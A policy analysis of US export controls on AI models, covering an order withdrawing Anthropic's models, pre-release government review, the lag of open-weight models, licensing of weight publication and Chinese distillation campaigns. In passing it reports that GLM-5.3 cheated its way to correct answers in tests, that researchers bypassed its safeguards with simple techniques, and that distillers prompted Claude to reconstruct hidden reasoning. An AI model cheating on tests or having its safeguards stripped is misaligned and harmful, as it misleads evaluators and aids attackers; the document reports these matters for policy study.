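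The order's largest immediate harm was to people using the models for defence. Security teams find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and an AI model that does this well is useful for the same reason that it is dangerous. Glasswing partners lost Mythos for two weeks. Attackers lost Fable, but kept GPT-5.5 and the other models that could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. For that technique, the order probably hurt defenders more than attackers. The balance would be different for an undiscovered jailbreak that exposed Mythos's full abilities, but nobody knows how likely one was during those 18 days.

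Allied governments were among the defenders affected. Axios reported that losing the two models had set back allies' cyber capabilities. The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, lost access while it was evaluating them. The exemption of 26 June restored Mythos to American organisations first. BIS's 2025 rule had given companies in Britain and 17 other allied countries a way to receive the weights themselves, but the June order put those countries' citizens in the same position as Chinese citizens.

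Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, responded to the order by warning that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The same article contrasted Lutnick's order, which made an American company cut off allies from an AI system they depended on, with a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier. The memorandum directed American security agencies to make sure that no company could cut off an AI system their own personnel depended on.

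Opponents of the 2025 chip limits had warned that unreliable American supply would push buyers towards China. An 18-day interruption is less serious than a permanent cap on chips, but a hosted service is easier to cut off without warning. A ministry that runs an open model on its own machines can keep using it whatever Washington decides. CEPA expected Chinese models with fewer safeguards to match Fable within months. If customers switch to those models, restricting access to American models will protect less each time the government does it.

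These problems came largely from the way Commerce acted, so they do not refute the general case for access controls. The second letter suggests a better design, in which vetted organisations can use the most capable version and everyone else gets a more restricted one. Anthropic had already divided its products roughly this way before the government intervened. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish its technical criteria under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items BIS has not yet permanently classified. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence.

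### Voluntary review before release

The administration had chosen a voluntary system ten days before the letter. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump told agencies to set up a framework under which developers could give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Developers could also work with the government to choose trusted partners for early use. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, but industry leaders argued that this would slow American companies relative to China. According to the R Street Institute, the final order explicitly ruled out any mandatory licence for new models.

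Anthropic had cooperated with this approach, and both the American and British governments had reviewed Fable before its launch. The letter of 12 June therefore left developers unsure how far they could rely on a successful review. That same week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model based on independent testing, with protection against arbitrary decisions. After the order, the company repeated that it supported such a power if Congress created it by statute with a fair and transparent process.

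Other developers seem to have concluded that they should cooperate before they are ordered to. On 26 June, OpenAI released its newest models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, although Commerce had sent it no public order. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward if the framework was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. He also said he did not think more regulation meant more security. A company that declines a voluntary review now has to consider that an is-informed letter may follow, although no court has decided whether such a letter is lawful.

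The White House finished the review framework in August 2026 and explained it to AI companies in private meetings, but did not plan to publish it. According to leaked details reported in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the government would evaluate cyber capabilities before release, but only for closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. It was unclear who would decide which models met that description.

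One of the main faults of the June order remains because of the secrecy. A developer outside the meetings cannot prepare for a standard it has not seen, and a foreign customer cannot judge how likely another interruption is. Congress and outside researchers also cannot check whether the government treats competing companies alike.

The framework also leaves out open-weight models, as the 2025 rule did. Tech Brew suggested two reasons. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so reviewing them would mean little, and the administration wants American companies to publish more open models to compete with China's. The first reason does not apply to testing the model's underlying abilities. Such a test would be most useful to the government just before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can switch the model off afterwards.

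## Open models: how long a closed lead lasts

The 2025 rule and the White House review framework both left out open-weight models. A control on closed weights can therefore protect a capability only until someone releases an equally good open-weight model, and BIS does not control when that happens. After that, a company that could not get a licence for the closed weights can download the equivalent for free.

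American developers don't determine how long a closed lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind it. If Congress had banned American companies from publishing weights, the strongest model available for download would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro.

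Restrictions on American models can also help Chinese developers find users. An essay in Lawfare pointed out that the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the June order took Anthropic's models offline, and promised that any business could run it on its own hardware. Z.ai must have prepared the release before it knew of the order, but the order gave it a good sales argument.

### Measuring the lag

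The open-model lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Raschka measured it with the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

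Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December. Three earlier models that Raschka listed, going back to Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, were 71 to 130 days behind at release.

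Epoch AI gets similar results with its own index. *Open-weight models*, its page of collected findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag corresponded to eight points on the index, which Epoch AI compared to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is longer for hacking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This estimate comes from an Epoch AI index that covers only cybersecurity.

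Several groups tested the older GLM-5.2, and its lag behind closed models varied with the test. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimated a lag of 3.4 months on general tests. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it 70 short hacking tasks and found it level with closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treated this result as weaker evidence because it had few such simulations and could not tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or had trouble carrying out a long plan.

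Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the same pattern. It was two months behind on Raschka's general index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5 on three newer attack simulations. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 almost five months before Kimi's weights came out.

Long tasks probably widen the gap because small differences in reliability add up. A model that completes each step 98 percent of the time will get through 32 steps in

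0.98^32 ≈ 52 percent

of its attempts. At 95 percent per step, it will finish only 19 percent of them.

Tests also differ in whether developers can see the questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and raise a model's scores without making it much more useful. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared nine public tests with eight private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Public scores alone may therefore make open models look closer to closed models than they are.

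### What the scores leave out

A model can also reach correct answers by cheating. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that GLM-5.3 did this in tests by the AI security company Irregular. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders trying to catch the intruder, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company.

AISI's tests also understate what open models can do because AISI did not tune the models for the task, which a determined attacker would do. Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attack run cost about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far in the simulation, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

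Scores usually leave out safeguards too. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A closed model with the same score may be much less useful to a criminal because its provider blocks such requests.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the threshold

A few weeks before BIS issued the 2025 rule, a Chinese model showed how loosely a model's capability depends on its training compute. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives

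6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or one-thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold.

The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged scores on four tests and got 94.1 for V3 and 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and puts V3 almost ten months behind, level with Claude 3 Opus. By either measure, DeepSeek was within a year of the best closed models, using about 3 percent of the computation at which the control would start.

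V3 showed how much a developer could do with fewer than 10^26 operations. No model had reached that threshold by then, so V3 did not make the control on any particular model pointless. Most foreign buyers could order about 1,700 chips without a licence. Those chips would have needed years to reach 10^26 operations, but they could train V3 in eight weeks. A company outside the partner countries could therefore have built a model of that quality with an order that the White House considered low-risk. If it had kept the weights closed, it could have sold them abroad without ECCN 4E091 applying.

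Better training methods widen this gap every year, because each capability takes less computation than before, while the threshold could never fall below 10^26.

### How long the 2025 rule would have held a model

Suppose the rule were still in force. Anthropic doesn't publish its training compute, so suppose also that its Fable models each took more than 10^26 operations to train. Under the rule's preamble, BIS would stop controlling a closed model once a more powerful open one existed.

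Raschka's figures give a rough estimate of how long the control would apply to each model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It must have scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337, because Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level. Fable 5 would therefore have stopped needing a licence within 148 days, by the time Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. Fable 5.1 dates from 1 September and scored at least as well as Kimi, so it would still have needed a licence in early December. Fable 5.2, released in November, led all public models with 368. If the lag stays between three and six months, Fable 5.2 would probably remain under control until between February and May 2027.

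A model stays under export control for longer than the lag at release suggests. Raschka measured the lag from the first closed model that Kimi equalled, but the exclusion would lift controls only from models that Kimi had overtaken, which are older. Private testing adds more time because the entry covers weights as soon as training passes 10^26 operations. If a developer tests a model for three months before launch, the model spends three more months under control.

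The choice of index could also change the result. On Artificial Analysis's second scale, the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its October launch and Fable 5.1 scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By that measure Kimi had overtaken Fable 5.1, and Anthropic could have sent Fable's weights to India once Moonshot published Kimi's. BIS never chose an index, so Anthropic would have had to ask. Under the EAR, agencies can take up to 90 days to decide a licence application, about as long as the whole lag on general tests.

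The operative text could have kept the same models under control for much longer, because it compares training operations and not capability. Suppose that a closed model took *r* times as many operations as the best open one. Suppose also that open developers publish their methods and triple their training compute every year, the rate that Anthropic cited for Chinese developers in 2025. The number of operations needed to match the best open model would then take at least

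ln(*r*) ÷ ln(3) years

to reach the closed model's count. That is one year if the closed developer used three times as much computation, and just over two years if it used ten times as much. The wait could be shorter if the open model had learned from a closed one, because of how BIS counts distillation.

So the controls would have protected a new model for around five months if read according to the preamble, and perhaps for a year or two under the binding text. The longer period would not have improved safety, because for most of it BIS would have refused an Indian company the weights of a model when the company could already download a better one.

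### Whether the newest models are the dangerous ones

Supporters of controls can accept all these figures, because the most capable models are nearly always closed, and when an open developer catches up with one, a newer one has usually taken its place. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up". On this view, controls protect whichever models are newest, and anyone who has to rely on open ones stays several months behind. CAISI, the US government's testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

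The newest models also matter most for defence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a better model than attackers, and need it first. If both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish repairing their software.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview supports this. In April 2026 the company gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that a similarly capable open model had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution was justified. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

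The head start came from Anthropic's decision to limit access, not from export law. An export control on the weights could have added little beyond requiring secure storage for any copies in foreign data centres.

Critics answer that an older model can be dangerous enough. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the web browser Firefox. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes security fixes shortly before it sends them to users. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from these fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each.

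In June 2026, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concluded that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities in trusted hands. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, was more hesitant after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treated that month as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But he thought the strain on security teams might be a sign of the system working, since more people were now finding and repairing flaws.

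The critics are right that open models can become more dangerous even if they stay the same number of months behind closed ones. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had broadly held since July, while open models had become more capable. An open model five months behind in 2026 can do far more harm than one five months behind in 2024. A head start is also more valuable to defenders who can use it, so the case for controlling the newest models depends on how much defenders can get done in a few months.

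### Licensing publication

If open models end each period of protection, a government could try to control their publication. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered this in a 2024 report. It described a range of restrictions, from a complete ban on distributing a model to a rule that developers could offer it only as a hosted service. The government could also require platforms that distribute models to remove restricted weights. NTIA found too little evidence to justify any of these restrictions at the time, but wanted the government to keep the option.

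NTIA called the open-model lag the "policymaking runway". A closed model shows what open ones will soon be able to do, so officials can test it and decide whether to act before an open equivalent comes out. Restricting a capability does little once a published model has it. For hacking, the government would have four to seven months to test the model, write a rule and start enforcing it. By comparison, BIS took eighteen months to formally repeal a rule it had already decided to drop.

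BIS would also have to change its own regulations, which exclude published technology and software because requiring an export licence accomplishes little once the public can freely obtain something. But the exclusion also protects publishing itself, which a control on open models would have to restrict. BIS could write an exception to the exclusion for weights, as it has for some encryption software, though an earlier attempt to control encryption was challenged in court.

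In the early 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. Bernstein sued in 1995. The following year, President Clinton moved most encryption software to the Commerce Department's control list, but the licence requirement stayed. It applied to source code on a disk or a website, though not to the same code printed in a book.

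In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licence requirement was an unlawful *prior restraint*, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse, faced no firm deadline in some cases and did not have to justify themselves to a court. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The 1999 opinion is therefore a well-known argument but not a binding precedent.

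Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The court also recognised that code makes computers do things, and that national security could justify regulating it in some circumstances. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

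Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. A programmer can learn how to solve a problem by reading source code, but nobody can learn that by reading a trillion numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that weights mainly work as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes a similar point and adds that courts have repeatedly upheld comparable restrictions even on source code. Another Lawfare essay warned lawmakers to choose carefully which part of an AI system they regulate, because courts could still strike down their laws on free-speech grounds. Researchers do study weights to find out how models work, and some developers publish them to contribute to that research, which a court could see as expression.

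Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argued that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections from the start, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. US law already has such protections for film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court promptly if they wanted to keep a ban in place, and to prove there that the film was unprotected. A licensing office for weights that followed the same rules would have a few weeks to test a model, and would then have to show a judge why publication was too dangerous.

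Secretary Lutnick's June order to Anthropic took effect without a court reviewing it first. The 2018 export control act also exempts BIS from most of the court review that agency decisions usually receive. Congress would therefore probably have to create a separate system for licensing publication instead of leaving it to BIS.

Even a well-designed system would not cover a model that Moonshot published from China. NTIA recognised that the success of restrictions would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones. An article in Just Security predicted that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective" and recommended deciding how to release each model according to its risks. That would be a reasonable standard for American developers, but as long as the best open models are Chinese, it would lengthen the lag only if Chinese developers followed it too.

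### Hosts, chips and training data

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argued that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Two possible chokepoints are the companies that host open models and the chips that run them.

Hosting matters because the best open models are too large for most people to run. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up six terabytes, so a user would need 75 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model. Storing the parameters less precisely reduces this, but most customers will still rent the model from a hosting company. The host then has much the same control over use as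 the developer of a closed model.

In September 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models and adding Moonshot to the Entity List, according to Lawfare. American exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on that list. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Anthropic said it also opposed a ban, but Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain from restrictions on open ones.

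Neither measure would do much about copies already abroad. An Entity List designation would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but would not remove existing copies of Kimi. Liability for American hosts could make misuse harder on their services, but would also deprive honest American customers of a cheap model. A hacking group could still rent the same model from a host in another country, and a government could run its own copy.

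Chips are harder to replace. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company can still rent about 760 H100 chips abroad. These could hold ten copies of Kimi, enough for a small team of hackers but not for a service with millions of users. Chip controls can also lengthen the lag, because they affect how soon a Chinese developer can train the next open model. An August 2026 article in Just Security accepted that export controls can gain time in this way, but doubted that they could still determine who leads in AI when open models spread new methods around the world.

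A developer can also make a model less dangerous before publishing it, usually by training it to refuse harmful requests. AISI says anyone with the weights can often easily undo this training. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it did safety work, Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Fasano and colleagues still got around the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques.

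It may be harder to restore knowledge that a model never learned. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal doubled the model's failure rate but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three attack simulations.

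Hacking ability is hard to remove from a model because it depends so much on ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a flaw in a customer's software already has most of the skills needed to exploit one, and customers pay for those skills. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised and few paying customers would miss it.

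## Distillation: what passes through permitted access

Open developers can catch up partly through distillation, by training on the answers of closed models. BIS expressly left API access uncontrolled when it imposed export controls on weights in 2025, so an imitator needed only an account and did not have to obtain the weights, which required a licence.

The rule might still have covered a distilled model if its developer kept the weights closed, because of how BIS counted generated data. But Moonshot and Z.ai publish their weights, so the rule would not have covered their models.

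### How one model learns from another

Before choosing each word, a language model assigns a probability to every word it might use next. In the original form of distillation, a weaker model, the student, learns to match all of the probabilities of a stronger model, the teacher. API customers generally see only the finished text, so developers who imitate a competitor train on the text alone. RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* gives this as the everyday meaning of distillation.

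The developer collects questions in the field where it wants the student model to improve, obtains the teacher model's answers, discards the poor ones and trains the student to predict the rest word by word. The Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a small academic case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

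This is usually an early step. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The teacher can also help with this stage by writing tasks or grading attempts.

A student model easily picks up its teacher's style, because it is trained to predict the teacher's wording. It may even pick up the teacher's name. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to answer that OpenAI had created it. These responses suggest that the training text included other models' answers, but they don't show how the developer obtained them, since plenty of AI-written text is on the open web.

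Developers particularly want reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, because a student model can learn from the steps as well as the result. However, a student can learn to imitate long reasoning without learning when a problem needs it. This happened in experiments for *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), where students used roughly 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as they had before distillation.

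Skills that the developer did not sample transfer poorly and may get worse. *ReAD* (2026) distilled one skill at a time, then tested the student models on a range of skills. More training improved the chosen skill further but harmed others more.

### How much ability the student gains

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (*The Distillation Game*, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter student model on worked solutions from a seven-billion-parameter teacher. On primary-school word problems, the teacher got 87 percent right and the trained student 57 percent. On competition mathematics, the teacher got 62 percent and the student 15 percent. Part of each student score reflects what the model could do before training, so the gain from distillation was smaller than the score itself.

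Distillation has limits even when the student has better access to its teacher. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), student models wrote their own attempts and learned from the teacher's word-by-word probabilities, which an API customer could not normally do. They became more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, but the range of problems they could solve at all barely changed. Smaller students also stayed further below the teacher. The leading Chinese models are hundreds of times larger than the students in these experiments, so they probably learn more from a teacher.

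The benefit also varies by task. In *Artifact Distillation* (2026), Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 used material from a stronger model without further training. Its accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on one set of problems and 18 on another, but did not improve on the other two. Its average running cost rose from $4.40 to $7.70 per 1,000 problems. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) advises developers to check that distillation has improved the student at all.

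### What the companies and agencies alleged

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to collect outputs from American models, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Anthropic published more detailed accusations on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. Anthropic's terms, not US export law, barred these companies from using Claude.

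Nathan Lambert converted the volumes into tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, the three campaigns compare as follows.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
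| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Coding, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding, use of tools |

Lambert considered DeepSeek's share negligible but thought the other two could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, the American open model Olmo 3 had a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, compared with $2 billion for the training cluster in the earlier example.

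Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service, so the true volume may be higher. It said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies, but it did not publish the underlying records. Google separately reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

The White House took up the accusations in April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo to federal agencies accusing mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, according to LawAI.

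On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies also alleged that distillation was the "critical core" of how the six companies developed models.

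Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after the original V3 and R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use, among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled.

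The agencies also alleged that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, Fable had been available for fewer than 20 days because of the June order. Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that this was probably too little time for Fable's data to influence K3, though the data could help later models.

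China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Chinese officials had been less categorical in private talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. They had a point about how common the practice is. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

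### Main cause or one of several

The US official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The volumes can't settle this because they measure how much text a company collected, not how much its model improved. A proper test would compare the same model trained with and without the American answers, but no Chinese developer has published one at full scale. What researchers know about the training process favours the second view.

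Beren (2026) argued in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distilled answers mainly give a student model a quick start by helping it solve enough problems for reinforcement learning to begin, and that most of the later progress comes from the student's own attempts. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason without this start, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation itself, and Lambert builds open models, so both have reasons to play down the problem. Anthropic has a reason to play it up, but it claimed only that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American models.

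Distillation probably matters most when a developer enters a field where its model is weak. Lambert gave the example of a physics test on which American models were far ahead. A first set of good answers could save a competitor months in such a field, but would add little where its own model already does well.

### What the remedies cost honest users

OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, but those terms are difficult to enforce. A Chinese intellectual property specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) said that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

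The terms do restrain developers who obey them. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. This was lawful because Kimi is open, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the same use of GPT or Claude. If the agencies are right about Moonshot, American developers may be learning from American models through a Chinese company that broke the rules.

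Providers can check their customers more carefully. Anthropic tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers had exploited most. These checks take time for students and small companies, and some will lack the required documents. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that AI companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Checks are also less effective against resellers. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation with other customers' requests.

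Rate limits have the same problem. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 each, which a programmer using an AI coding tool all day might reach within weeks. A cap low enough to stop the campaign would therefore have stopped many paying customers too. Providers have more success looking for coordinated accounts that send variations of the same request, but this requires them to inspect more of what honest customers write.

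Hiding a model's reasoning traces makes its outputs less useful for training, but it also makes it harder for users to check how the model reached its answer, which matters in medicine or law. The protection is incomplete. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to get Claude to reconstruct its reasoning, and Allouah and colleagues found that student models learned something even from the summaries that commercial providers show.

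The three agencies recommended that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the agencies also advised providers not to tell these customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 99 percent of distillers but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest users. Among a million accounts, it would flag 990 distillers and 9,990 honest users. About ten honest users would get worse answers for every distiller who did, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that these users would have no way to know.

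Altering the teacher's answers may also be a weak defence. Allouah and colleagues tested a method that cut the student's score on the word problems from 57 to 34 percent, but the score recovered to 52 percent when training gave more weight to the most useful examples. The defence also lowered the teacher's accuracy by five percentage points and nearly tripled the time it took to produce answers.

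Sanctions would fall on named companies instead of on every suspicious account. The threat of losing American chips or customers could deter a large company that sells abroad. But the government would need better evidence than a list of models with doubtful dates, and honest customers of the Chinese companies would lose a cheap supplier. Sanctions would be less effective against resellers, who can reopen under another name.

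A licence requirement for access would reach further, if courts accepted that access can be an export, but it would subject every foreign customer to the identity checks that distillers already evade. A short list of vetted users, as with Mythos, would be easier to enforce, but everyone else would have to wait for the model's most useful abilities. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicted that ending distillation entirely would temporarily set back some Chinese developers, especially the independent ones. Large technology companies have more data of their own, and China has plenty of experts who could write training examples.

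### Why the imitator still needs chips

A developer has to train a capable model of its own before a teacher model's answers are much use. Even 400 billion tokens from Claude would equal less than 3 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. The developer would still have to find the rest of the text and pay for the computation.

Reinforcement learning requires additional computing power. Lambert wrote that generating the student model's attempts takes most of the computing power at this stage, and that another model's attempts can't replace them. Distillation lets a developer use some of the teacher's computing power, since American chips produce the answers, and this weakens chip controls a little. Anthropic concluded that distillation instead strengthens the case for chip controls, because a company with few chips can't make full use of what it collects. Both effects are real, but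 the second is probably larger for a developer trying to match the best models.

A developer that distills another company's model also has to wait for that model to be released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. It still had to filter the answers, train on them and test the result. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, came from the developers with the most computing power.

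A distilled model can outperform the model whose outputs it was trained on. The White House memo stated that distilled models do not match the original's full performance, but Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argued that this was no longer consistently true and cited the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Lambert noted that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had once been ahead of the larger Opus, partly because of distillation within the company. To overtake the leading developer, though, a developer that relies on distillation has to improve its models faster than the leader does, which requires its own research and chips.

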